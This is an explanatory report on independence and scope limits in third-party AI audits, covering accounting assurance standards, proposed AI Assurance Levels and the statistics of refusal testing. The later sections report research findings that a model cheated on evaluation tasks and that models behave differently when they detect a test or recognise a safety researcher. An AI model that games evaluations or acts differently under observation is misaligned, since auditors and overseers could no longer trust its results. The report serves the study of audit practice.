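# Independence and Scope Limits of Third-Party AI Auditors

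## What is a third-party AI audit, and who carries it out?

A third-party AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the company behind it, by a person or body outside both that company and its customers. The name and much of the vocabulary come from financial auditing, in which an accounting firm checks a company's accounts for shareholders and lenders. AI audits range from a small firm comparing how often a hiring program rejects men and women to a team of researchers reading the confidential records of a company that develops frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Some auditors give a verdict, but many provide test results, records or recommendations and leave the verdict to somebody else.

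The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights nonprofit, warned in *Assessing AI* (2025) that people often use "audit" interchangeably with "evaluation", "assurance" or "red-teaming" (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), and that the terms risk losing their meaning.

### First-, second- and third-party review

In a first-party review, a company examines itself, as when a developer's own staff test a new model before release. In a second-party review, a customer examines a supplier. For example, a hospital might try out a vendor's diagnostic software before signing the contract. In a third-party review, the examiner is neither selling nor buying the system.

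Self-review has advantages because staff know the system and can open every file. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, judged in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' internal evaluations were more mature and robust than independent ones, and suited many companies for that reason. But the agency thought self-assessment unlikely to be enough, since a company may go easy on its own work and often keeps the results private. A customer has better reasons to be strict, but the hospital tests only for what it needs to know, so the next buyer has to start again.

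A third party can in principle serve all the buyers at once, along with regulators and the public, but it usually lacks access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company's statements about its own models draw on inside knowledge but carry little credibility, while outsiders may be free of conflicts of interest but still see too little to assess the risk. A good audit needs both credibility and access, which are in tension because the company normally controls access.

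The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, says third-party assessments may help to confirm safety claims, add independence of method and supplement the companies' expertise. In this view, the outsider supports the company's internal process. Brundage and colleagues want a more adversarial audit, in which the outsider checks claims that skeptical readers have no reason to take on trust.

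### The parts of an audit

An audit involves three parties. The company makes a claim, such as "our accounts are accurate" or "our model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe", and the auditor examines it. The intended users, who may be customers, regulators, investors or sometimes the public, depend on the auditor's report because they rarely see the underlying evidence. If a company hires an expert to look for faults and keeps the report private, the work may be worth the money, but it is closer to consulting because it has no outside users.

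An audit has four parts: the subject matter being examined, the criteria for judging it, the evidence the auditor gathers, and the conclusion the auditor reaches by comparing that evidence with the criteria.

A recent example comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined one section of a report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on the dangers of AI automating research and development. The criteria included an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set for itself. For evidence, METR had a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data. METR concluded that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of mid-July were low, as the company had argued, but that those models had plausibly already crossed the warning threshold.

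Criteria are the part of an audit most often missing in AI. Accountants judge a company's books by standards that the company did not write, whereas METR had to work with a threshold that Anthropic had chosen. Without criteria, an auditor can describe what it found but has no basis for calling it good enough. NTIA argued in 2024 that independent evaluations presented as audits would need criteria for both the audit and the auditor. Until the field agrees on these, an examiner has to weigh many factors, and readers cannot interpret the result unless the examiner discloses the scope and method of the work.

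Four neighboring terms are worth keeping apart:

- **Evaluation** covers any activity that measures or analyzes an AI system or the organization running it. This is the broad sense that Brundage and colleagues give the word.
- **An audit**, in their stricter sense, is a systematic examination by a qualified party, based on evidence, to provide assurance that a claim is accurate or that a company meets a standard. Auditors can offer more or less assurance depending on how much they check.
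- **Certification** is a formal statement that a product, process or organization meets a standard.
- **Accreditation** concerns the examiner. An authoritative body finds that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial for a defined kind of work.

In the hiring example, a laboratory that measures how often the program rejects women has evaluated it. If the laboratory then judges the vendor's claim of equal treatment against a stated rule, it has carried out an audit. If the program passes, a certifier might issue a certificate. The employer would learn from accreditation whether the laboratory was competent at this kind of testing.

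### Who does the work

Model evaluators, many of them nonprofits, test what frontier models can do and how they tend to behave. They deliver measurements and, increasingly, written critiques of developers' own arguments about risk. For example, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report arguing that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low, and found that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a more structured design, in which the evaluator tries to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and publicly reports the outcome. Government institutes in Britain and the United States do similar testing. Brundage and colleagues report that the institutes' pre-release tests found safety issues that developers then fixed.

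Accounting firms usually examine a company's internal controls, the routines by which it keeps data secure or catches mistakes, and deliver a formal report under professional rules. For technology companies, the best-known report is the SOC 2 examination, which covers controls over security and related matters. Accountants have begun to add AI testing to it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a joint offering from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, a company that works on insuring AI. It pairs a SOC 2 examination with a separate certification for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which includes quarterly technical tests. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but reasonably argues that technical evaluators understand models and attacks, assurance professionals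 understand governance and controls, and neither background qualifies a person to assess everything.

Certification bodies check a product or organization against a published standard and issue a certificate if it passes. Brundage and colleagues cite Underwriters Laboratories, the American product-testing organization, as evidence that companies will pay for certification voluntarily when buyers avoid goods without a trusted mark. In AI, the certificate often covers how a company manages its AI work, under a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, rather than how a particular model behaves.

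Specialist algorithm auditors answer narrower questions, typically about one use of software in hiring, lending or insurance. They compare outcomes between groups of people and deliver a statistical report, sometimes with a public summary. A 2021 New York City law requiring employers to have automated hiring tools audited made this work more widely known.

Consultancies provide advice and testing, usually to the client's management, and some now work on frontier models. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes a plan for a team from Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to red-team models, assess their alignment (whether they pursue the aims their developers intended) and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Consultancies also help clients design controls,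 which is awkward if the same firm later reviews them. Desai makes this point about assessors generally.

Compliance-software vendors offer the service least like an audit. They sell platforms that store policies, send questionnaires to staff, collect logs and match each document to a requirement in a law or standard. The customer gets a workflow and an organized file of evidence, which an auditor may later use. A green tick on the dashboard often means only that somebody has uploaded a document, not that anyone has checked its accuracy.

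These categories overlap, and one firm may sell several of the services. The work a provider delivered is a better guide to an engagement's value than how the provider describes itself.

### When an evaluator is taken for an auditor

On 30 May 2024 Beth Barnes, then METR's head of research, posted a statement called *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*. It said that METR "has not intended to claim to have audited anything" or to claim that it provided meaningful oversight. Barnes acknowledged "some confusion" and asked people not to think of METR as having audited Anthropic's Claude or OpenAI's 2023 model, GPT-4. The work had consisted of informal pilots or research collaborations.

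Barnes gave three reasons. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement, with no right or responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering its findings when deciding whether to release the models. And METR had lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. OpenAI let the testers try several early versions of GPT-4 but did not let them fine-tune the model (train it further to bring out hidden abilities). They never saw the final version, which had capability improvements relevant to the risks they were testing for.

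The GPT-4 work had two of an audit's three roles, a company and an examiner, but no intended users to whom the examiner could report. The version tested also differed from the one the public received. An outsider who knew only that independent experts had examined the model before release could hardly have known this. Financial auditors call a similar problem the "expectations gap". The public believes that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, but the auditor has agreed to do less than that.

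METR's role has since grown. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. Brundage and colleagues count a METR review of Anthropic's work on sabotage risk among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four levels of assurance. Three of the paper's many authors were at METR. The label fits METR better than it did in 2024, though whether it applies still depends on whose definition one uses.

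### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Outside evaluators were a specialist concern until 2026, when companies, lawmakers and the White House all began to rely on them within a few months. In June, two California legislators said they would amend their separate bills to work together on standards for third-party assessment (MLex, *California lawmakers proposing third-party assessments of AI systems*, 2026). By August, state and federal legislators were proposing third-party auditors for advanced models (Whitford, *Auditing pitch sparks US debate about how to hold AI companies accountable*, 2026).

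In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators among its staff, and named METR as an example. The evaluators would "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", in a passage that *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes and attacks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge that month, and in November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, as *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts.

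Six companies joined President Trump in signing a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) lists one of its steps as a partnership with an "independent external auditor" to assess whether each company's controls work. In December the six agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) notes that they set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

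Standards for third-party AI audits have not kept pace with their use. Brundage and colleagues found that, at the end of 2025, most evaluators of frontier AI had only the access of an ordinary user, and those with more usually worked under confidential, one-off contracts. Desai complains that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor or what independence requires, so two developers could honor the same promise with assessments of very different rigor. When Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, it conceded that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way of paying for them.

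Auditors may face a more basic problem than missing paperwork. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who works with METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argued that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature. Cotra writes that AI companies' claims about the risk of humans losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Cotra would rather have outside investigators produce and publish far more evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to form their own view of it.

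## How does providing evidence differ from giving assurance?

Cotra's proposal to publish evidence and let other scientists judge it depends on a distinction accountants already make in their professional standards. Someone who provides evidence reports facts and leaves readers to draw their own conclusions, while someone who gives assurance draws a conclusion for them and signs it. Both can get facts wrong, but the assurance provider can also misjudge whether the facts are enough to support the conclusion.

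Accounting firms sell both kinds of work under separate rules. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes standards that many countries use, and the AICPA writes the American equivalents, whose section numbers begin with "AT-C". In the table, the "practitioner" is the accountant or other professional who does the work.

| Engagement | Who chooses the procedures | How much evidence | Form of the result | Who makes the judgement |
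|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory work | Client and adviser | As much as the client wants | Observations and recommendations | The client |
| Agreed-upon procedures (ISRS 4400; AT-C 215) | Client and practitioner, from an agreed list | Enough to complete the list | Each step and its factual result | The readers |
| Limited assurance (ISAE 3000; AT-C 210, a "review") | The practitioner | Enough to raise users' confidence meaningfully | "Nothing has come to our attention" to suggest the claim is wrong | The practitioner |
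| Reasonable assurance (ISAE 3000; AT-C 205, an "examination") | The practitioner | Enough to make a wrong conclusion acceptably unlikely | "In our opinion", the claim is fairly stated | The practitioner |

The order reflects how much the practitioner promises, not how hard the practitioner works. A limited assurance engagement that takes two weeks produces a conclusion, but agreed-upon procedures do not, even if they take a year.

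### What each engagement involves

In advisory work, the client and the adviser agree on the scope, and the report is generally for the client alone. The IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the main international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements, does not cover consulting. But it does apply to any service that meets the definition of assurance, whatever the firm calls it. The standard exempts opinions that are incidental to another job if the report is only for named users and they have agreed in writing that it is not assurance.

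In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, the practitioner carries out steps that the client has accepted as suitable for the purpose. The IAASB's *ISRS 4400 (Revised)* (2020) limits the findings to facts that another practitioner, following the same steps, could be expected to reproduce. In one of its model reports, on a company's purchasing, the practitioner obtains a list of 125 contracts, selects the 37 worth more than $25,000, and checks whether at least three approved contractors bid for each. One contract, worth $65,000, had no bidding, which management attributed to an emergency. The practitioner reports the missing bids and the explanation, but gives no view on whether the explanation is adequate or whether the company's purchasing is done properly.

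Before taking the job, the practitioner still has to judge whether the client chose the procedures to bias readers' decisions, and should turn the work down if that is apparent. The international ethics code does not require independence for agreed-upon procedures, but the report must disclose whether any independence requirement applied. American rules do require the accountant to be independent of the company responsible for the subject matter.

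American accountants used to need the readers' agreement as well. The Journal of Accountancy's *More flexibility for agreed-upon procedures* (2020) illustrates the change with a landlord who hires an accountant to check the maintenance costs charged to tenants. Under the old rule, the tenants could use the report only if they had agreed in advance that the checks were sufficient. Since the AICPA revised its standard, the landlord's acknowledgment is enough, and the accountant may issue the report for general use. The PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, still uses the older approach. Its *AT Section 201* makes the named readers responsible for the sufficiency of the procedures and restricts the report to them. Under the AICPA's rule, an AI vendor can help choose the tests, pay for them and send the results to every prospective customer, even though none of those customers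 had any say in what the accountant tested.

In a limited assurance engagement, the practitioner chooses the procedures. The practitioner concentrates on the places where a claim is most likely to be wrong, and relies more on questions to staff and comparisons between figures than an auditor of accounts would. If something looks amiss, the practitioner must keep investigating until they can conclude that the claim is probably sound or that it is wrong. The Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed revisions to examination and review engagements in the attestation standards* discusses American drafts from 2026, which reaffirm that asking questions is not sufficient by itself. The drafts also treat the evidence in a review as the same in kind as that in an examination, with only the required amount differing. They may not affect practice for some time, since RSM's *Response Template for Exposure Draft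 of Proposed SSAE* gives a proposed effective date of June 2029.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner also studies the company's internal controls and, where the conclusion depends on them, tests whether they work. The opinion is positive but not certain, because practitioners test samples and much of their evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive.

Both reasonable and limited assurance require suitable criteria. The IAASB lists five characteristics of suitable criteria (relevance, completeness, reliability, neutrality and understandability) and requires that the intended users have access to the criteria. A practitioner who finds the criteria unsuitable must normally refuse to treat the job as assurance. Switching from reasonable to limited assurance doesn't help, because criteria that are unsuitable for one are unsuitable for the other. The practitioner may, however, give assurance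 on only one aspect of the subject, if suitable criteria exist for it. This may be the standard's most useful provision for AI, because there are no agreed criteria for "safe", but a company might be able to define "refuses a harmful request".

Few accountants could test such a claim alone. An accountant may bring in a specialist, but must assess the specialist's competence and objectivity and remains solely responsible for the conclusion. IAASB (2026) has amended its rules on outside experts for both assurance and agreed-upon procedures. The changes apply to engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026.

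### One chatbot, four reports

Suppose a company claims that its chatbot refuses at least 98% of harmful requests. A tester sends the chatbot 1,000 harmful prompts, and it refuses 985 of them, or 98.5%.

The result is encouraging but could be due to chance. If the prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests the claim covers, the 95% confidence interval for the true refusal rate runs from about 97.5% to 99.1%. A chatbot with a true rate of exactly 98% would do at least this well about 15% of the time. For the whole interval to be above 98%, the chatbot would have had to refuse at least 989 of the 1,000 prompts, or 98.5% of a sample of slightly more than 3,000.

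An adviser would probably care most about the 15 failures. The adviser might tell the company that most of them involved requests to play a fictional character, and recommend more training on such prompts and then another test. The report need not mention the 98% claim. Management decides what to do next, and customers may never hear of the report.

A report on **agreed-upon procedures** might read: "We submitted the 1,000 prompts in Appendix A to version 4.1 of the chatbot. By the definition in Appendix B, it refused 985. We list the other 15 in Appendix C." The accountant could calculate the confidence interval if the procedures included the formula, but could not add that the result supports the claim. The definition in Appendix B must be precise enough for a second accountant to get equivalent results. It needs rules for answers that begin with a refusal and then supply half the recipe,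 and for prompts that the chatbot answers differently on different days.

For **limited assurance**, the accountant would first ask whether the definition of a harmful request was fair, where the prompts came from, and how the result compared with the company's own tests. If the answers raised no concern, the accountant could write, "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong." The accountant could truthfully sign that statement because the observed rate is above 98%. But a customer might easily read it as confirmation of the claim, although a true rate of 97.6% would also fit the evidence. The accountant must therefore also summarize the work in the report and warn that the assurance is substantially lower than in a reasonable assurance engagement. If the company's own tests had shown a rate of 96%, the accountant would have had to find out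 why before signing.

For reasonable assurance, the accountant would have to state in the report, "In our opinion, the claim that the chatbot refuses at least 98% of harmful requests is fairly stated, in all material respects." If even a small shortfall from 98% would matter to users, 985 refusals are not enough to support that opinion. The accountant could run a larger test, designed in advance so that nobody stops it when the results look favorable. The company could lower its claim to 97%, which the existing results support. If neither happened, the accountant would have to qualify the conclusion, decline to give one for lack of evidence, or withdraw. An adverse opinion would also be wrong, because the test has not shown that the claim is false.

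The accountant has some discretion over what counts as material. If users would not care about a shortfall of less than one percentage point, and the accountant had decided this before testing, 985 refusals could support a positive opinion. The standard also does not prescribe a 95% interval. The IAASB considers that the level of assurance ordinarily cannot be quantified, and it leaves the sufficiency of evidence to professional judgement. Readers of the agreed-upon procedures report each have to make these choices themselves.

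In this example, the company made a claim and the accountant checked it. American standards also allow the practitioner to measure the subject directly and then give an opinion on the result, according to MNCPA, Minnesota's society of accountants. Evaluators of frontier models often work in a similar way, but measurement by itself does not make their work assurance.

### Where compliance platforms fit

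Compliance-software vendors give no assurance with the evidence, workflow and recommendations they sell, and the three belong in different places.

Workflow, such as reminders to update a policy or a form for approving a new model, is part of how the company runs itself, not an engagement. Recommendations are advisory work. The IAASB lets a practitioner make recommendations alongside agreed-upon procedures, but requires the two to be clearly separated, in different documents or at least different sections, so that readers don't mistake advice for findings. A dashboard that shows a test score beside a suggested fix and a green tick mixes advice with findings.

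A platform supplies evidence from which someone else draws a conclusion. The IAASB generally treats evidence as more reliable when it comes from outside the company or when the practitioner observes something directly. An uploaded policy document is weak by both measures. An automated test is better. A tool that sends a fixed set of prompts to a model and logs each reply does much of what an accountant would do under agreed-upon procedures, but it lacks a practitioner who has asked whether the procedures suit the purpose, follows an ethics code, and signs the findings.

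Some platforms also connect their customers with accounting firms, which raises a separate concern about the firms. The Journal of Accountancy has reported accountants' warnings that a push for high-volume SOC work, sold as "fast and easy", may reduce quality and objectivity. It has also published guidance on ethics risks involving SOC tool providers, including conflicts of interest.

Accounting firms can also blur the line between evidence and assurance. Sensiba's *AI Accuracy*, a sales page from an American accounting firm, offers an agreed-upon procedures report on AI systems. It promises "audit-ready" evidence for customers' purchasing teams, along with third-party validation and lower legal liability. This type of report can provide evidence, but "validation" suggests a favorable conclusion, which the report cannot contain. The page also uses the word "attestation", which is correct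 under American rules because the AICPA counts agreed-upon procedures as one of three types of attestation engagement. A buyer would be wrong, however, to take the word to mean that an accountant has vouched for the system.

### Why accountants guard the word "assurance"

Danielle Supkis Cheek, an executive at the accounting-software company Caseware, said in the Journal of Accountancy article *A new frontier* that "assurance" is often "a regulated term". Caseware calls its product an "evaluation report" because in some places a firm can get into trouble for misusing "assurance".

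The word "assurance" implies obligations to readers. An accountant who claims to have followed ISAE 3000 must meet independence and other ethical requirements, belong to a firm with a system of quality control, and keep records that would let an experienced outsider understand the work. Practitioners who are not accountants may also use the standard if they are subject to requirements at least as demanding. If a company restricts the scope so tightly that the practitioner expects to be unable to reach a conclusion, the practitioner must normally refuse to take the job on as assurance.

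Accountants are also careful with words that could imply assurance. In its guidance on agreed-upon procedures, the IAASB warns against "audit", "review", "opinion", "we certify" and "we verify", and against loose terms such as "significant". AI companies and their evaluators use several of these words freely. Anthropic's September pledge used "verify", and METR calls its critiques "reviews". Both words are ordinary English, but an accountant can't tell from them what level of assurance to expect.

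### The four AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for frontier AI. A level describes how confident the auditor can be and does not grade the company, so an auditor could in principle conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

| Level | Duration | Main access | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
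|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of a model, with safety filters on or off; a little internal information | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already possible |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some view of the model's internals; sampled logs, incident records and safety documents; staff interviews | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
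| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to models and training data; authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027, with heavy investment |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027, with heavy investment |

The paper attaches "very high uncertainty" to the costs. It recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

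At AAL-1, auditors can find obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents, and dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out, such as writing working code for a cyberattack. They are likely to miss abilities that take skill to draw out, systems the company hasn't mentioned, and anything it hides on purpose. In the paper's sample conclusion, auditors who spent three weeks querying the model "found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks".

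At AAL-2, auditors rerun some of the company's evaluations and check whether staff follow its policies. This can expose sloppy practice and cherry-picked results, but not careful fraud or problems in areas the auditors didn't sample. The example conclusion for this level is that the auditors reproduced the company's evaluations and "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment".

AAL-3 auditors watch major decisions as they happen. They should catch most concealment, including large secret training runs if the company's records of computing use are good enough. They could then report that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". But they still have to assume that the monitoring equipment works and that at least one auditor is honest and competent. AAL-4 is for readers who won't assume the monitoring is sound, such as two governments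 checking each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Auditors would use hardware and cryptographic records to confirm that a company had kept to agreed restrictions, even if it were trying to cheat. An entirely new method of evasion or an unknown flaw in well-studied cryptography could still let a violation go undetected.

An auditor could check more about the chatbot company's 985 refusals at each higher level. An AAL-1 auditor could repeat the test but would have to take the company's word that customers get the same version. An AAL-2 auditor would check this and also look for signs that the model behaves differently when it detects a test. An AAL-3 auditor would notice if the company later loosened the safety filter, and an AAL-4 auditor should notice even if the company had falsified its logs.

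These levels are not equivalent to the accountants' terms. Both schemes use "limited assurance" for less thorough work, but at AAL-1 the auditor relies heavily on formal statements by the company's staff. The IAASB requires practitioners to ask for such statements, yet does not regard them as sufficient evidence on their own. An AAL-1 auditor does test the model directly, so the evidence is weak mainly for claims about the company. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields, but include them because they still provide meaningfully better evidence than self-assessment.

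AAL-2's "moderate assurance" has no counterpart in accounting. Accounting's limited assurance covers everything from slightly more than inconsequential to just below reasonable, and readers have to consult the summary of work to learn where a report falls. GAO, the US government's audit office, objected to something similar in the AICPA's 2026 drafts, a review standard with unusually demanding procedures. GAO feared that users would think these reviews gave more assurance than others, and argued that anyone who needs more should commission an examination. AI auditors have a better reason to create intermediate levels, since the highest level of assurance is not yet achievable for them.

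The paper's sample conclusions also vary in kind. "We followed these steps and reproduced these results" could appear in an agreed-upon procedures report. To make this assurance in the accountants' sense, the auditor would have to add what claim the results support, by what criteria, and whether the evidence is enough, even if the team had months of deep access.

### Is evidence without a conclusion good enough?

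A practitioner who declines to give a conclusion when criteria are immature is following the rules. Accounting Today's *Accountants well positioned to meet growing demand for AI assurance* covers a report in which two accounting bodies named the lack of suitable criteria as one of the more prominent obstacles to assurance on AI. Supkis Cheek described a "scope negotiation" that takes place when there is no comprehensive framework, in which the vendor considers which risks it wants to address and the choice of criteria follows from that. An opinion based on such criteria might reflect the negotiation more than the system. A list of tests and results at least shows readers what the tester did.

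Readers also differ in what they need. A refusal rate of 98.5% may satisfy a company whose chatbot helps staff find documents but alarm one whose chatbot talks to teenagers. A single opinion on whether the model meets a 98% threshold would not help either company much, whereas both could use the raw results and the list of failures. No amount of testing can show everything about a model, so a firm conclusion could easily overstate the evidence.

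The objection to evidence-only work is that customers see an independent firm's name and infer a verdict the firm never gave, which is the expectations gap again. Meanwhile, the firm has taken on little of the risk that would make a verdict worth having. CAMICO, which insures accounting firms, has described traditional agreed-upon procedures as the least "risky" service and "all but bulletproof" for the accountant. The reports contain disclaimers, but these help only readers who see and understand them.

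Each argument seems right for a different kind of reader. A regulator or a large bank can employ people to examine the prompts, rerun some of them and decide whether 985 refusals are enough, and may well prefer evidence to someone else's opinion. A small business choosing a chatbot can't do this, and is the customer most likely to mistake the report for an endorsement. The AICPA's revised rule, which lets the vendor approve the procedures and circulate the report to anyone, suits the bank better than the small business.

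If buyers accept evidence-only reports as if they were assurance, a vendor has little incentive to pay for an assurance engagement it might fail, or to help agree on the criteria that would make failure possible. The best excuse for evidence-only work now is that these criteria are immature, but treating such work as assurance could unnecessarily delay their development.

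## Why do AI auditors rarely say that a system is safe?

Agreed criteria would make a verdict possible, but auditors would still hesitate to call a system safe. Tests can miss rare failures, and testers may not know how to bring out everything a model can do. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, and companies keep changing their systems. These problems matter more for broader claims, so an auditor may be willing to report that a chatbot refused 985 of 1,000 prompts but not that it is safe.

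### What would "safe" mean?

Calling a system "safe" means little until someone specifies which harms count, how often they may happen, and who will use the system. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable if a failure is a rude reply, but not if it is a workable recipe for a nerve agent. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that the field has no technical standards for testing the dangerous capabilities of frontier models, so assessors design their studies differently and their results are hard to compare. Under the safety frameworks of the Forum's members, the developers themselves evaluate whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

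Auditors need criteria even to count failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that the same model has a higher failure rate under a stricter scoring rule that treats borderline answers as harmful. METR (2026) had a similar difficulty when it tried to measure how long a software task OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete. It detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model in the same setup, and the measurement depended heavily on how METR treated those attempts.

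### What a perfect score proves

If a tester sends a chatbot 300 harmful prompts and it refuses every one, its true failure rate may still be above zero. A chatbot with failure rate *p* has a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of passing *n* independent tests in a row. At a 2% failure rate, it would have only about a 0.2% chance of passing all 300, so the perfect score is strong evidence against a rate that high. But at a 0.5% failure rate, it would have about a 22% chance, so the tester can't rule out that rate.

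Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%. To find the highest failure rate that a perfect score leaves open, they solve

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

This is the **rule of three**. With 300 tests, the limit is 3/300, or 1%, which would mean 10,000 failures in a million comparable requests. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, because the rule gives only the highest failure rate that reasonably fits the result.

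Doctors have used the rule for decades. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from a major injury to a blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the series. Eypasch thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to recommend an operation based on one such series.

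Showing that an AI system rarely fails takes a very large number of tests. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million requests, a tester would need about three million tests without a failure. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined had 2,100 prompts. A system with a perfect score on it could still fail about 1,400 times in a million requests.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, but they often aren't, because people write test prompts by varying a few templates. If the 300 prompts came in families of 25, and answers within each family were even slightly correlated (0.1), Kaur's rough correction would make them equivalent to about 88 independent tests. The limit would rise from 1% to more than 3%.

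The most important assumption is that the tests resemble real use. If they don't, a perfect score puts no limit on failures in practice. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the queries. But this shows only that the tests differ from ordinary use, which is expected because the prompts imitate attackers. The assumption matters most for real attacks, and Kaur knew of no large public collection of them to compare with the test prompts, so nobody outside the companies can easily check whether the two are alike.

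### Abilities that the test does not bring out

The rule of three accounts for bad luck in sampling, but not for a test method that would rarely have brought out the ability at all. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, has a simulated computer network called "The Last Ones", which it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours to break into. No model AISI tested could finish the job until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. A tester who stopped at 20 million could have accurately reported that every model failed, and readers would have wrongly concluded that none of them could break in.

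The tests can also be too easy to show the limits of a model's abilities. The longest task in AISI's set of narrower hacking exercises would take a person 12 hours. Two models from earlier in 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, succeeded at the longest tasks nearly every time, so AISI couldn't tell how quickly they would become unreliable on longer ones.

*Frontier Lag* (2026), a study of how academic papers report what AI can do, argues that a claim about a model's abilities is only a claim about a testing setup unless it states the method used to draw those abilities out. This seems right. As a practical remedy, Kaur recommends first trying the method on a model known to have the dangerous ability, to see how often it succeeds, and estimating how often it raises a false alarm on an acceptable model.

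In Kaur's illustration, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. If the success rate on acceptable models were 85%, a failed campaign would lower the odds by a factor of only 1.5. Kaur reports that laboratories often build suitable reference models, but that almost none publish how often their methods succeed on them.

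### Models that notice the test or the tester

A good method can still give a misleading result if the model recognizes the test. Abdelnabi and Salem found in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* that reasoning models sometimes changed their behavior when they detected an evaluation, and could comply more readily with harmful prompts if no real consequences seemed likely. Such a model would look more dangerous in the test than it is in use, while a model that behaved better under observation would look safer than it is.

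The identity of the tester may matter as well. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, in *User awareness in frontier models*, a study that the nonprofit lab Transluce published in August 2026, gave Anthropic's Claude 280 different user identities through an email address, a folder name and a short memory file. The identities came in four groups of 70:

- well-known people in AI, with a deliberate lean toward safety researchers
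- invented people with the same employers
- celebrities from outside AI
- ordinary Americans, who served as the baseline

For each identity, Claude then completed about 100 items in each of four tasks. It predicted its own behavior in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. None of the tasks directly concerned who the user was.

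The average effects were small. With well-known AI people, Claude's confidence fell by 1.4 percentage points that it would act as it had predicted and by 1.5 points that it would solve the problems. It graded answers 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. It reasoned before answering 4 percentage points more often in the ethical dilemmas and 10 points more often on borderline requests. It refused outright at similar rates.

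A few names had much larger effects. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence in its own behavior fell by 5 points, and Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat borderline requests as suspicious. The researchers also compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two models reported lower confidence in their own behavior with Askell, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The researchers found no sign that any of the people named had sought special treatment.

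The study didn't directly test whether models behave differently for auditors. The closest test was a smaller experiment with 32 invented employees of AI companies. When the researchers described these employees as testing Claude for misaligned behavior, Claude again became less confident and reasoned more often, and these changes were sometimes larger than those for the famous names. But most of the study measured answers to fixed prompts rather than performance on critical tasks, and a pilot in which Claude judged whether other models had cheated found no effect.

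A shift of one or two points would overturn few audit findings, but an auditor could hardly have noticed it, which is more worrying. In the main experiment, Claude's visible reasoning mentioned recognizing the user in fewer than 1% of the cases checked. Some older models mentioned it far more often, one of them 64% of the time.

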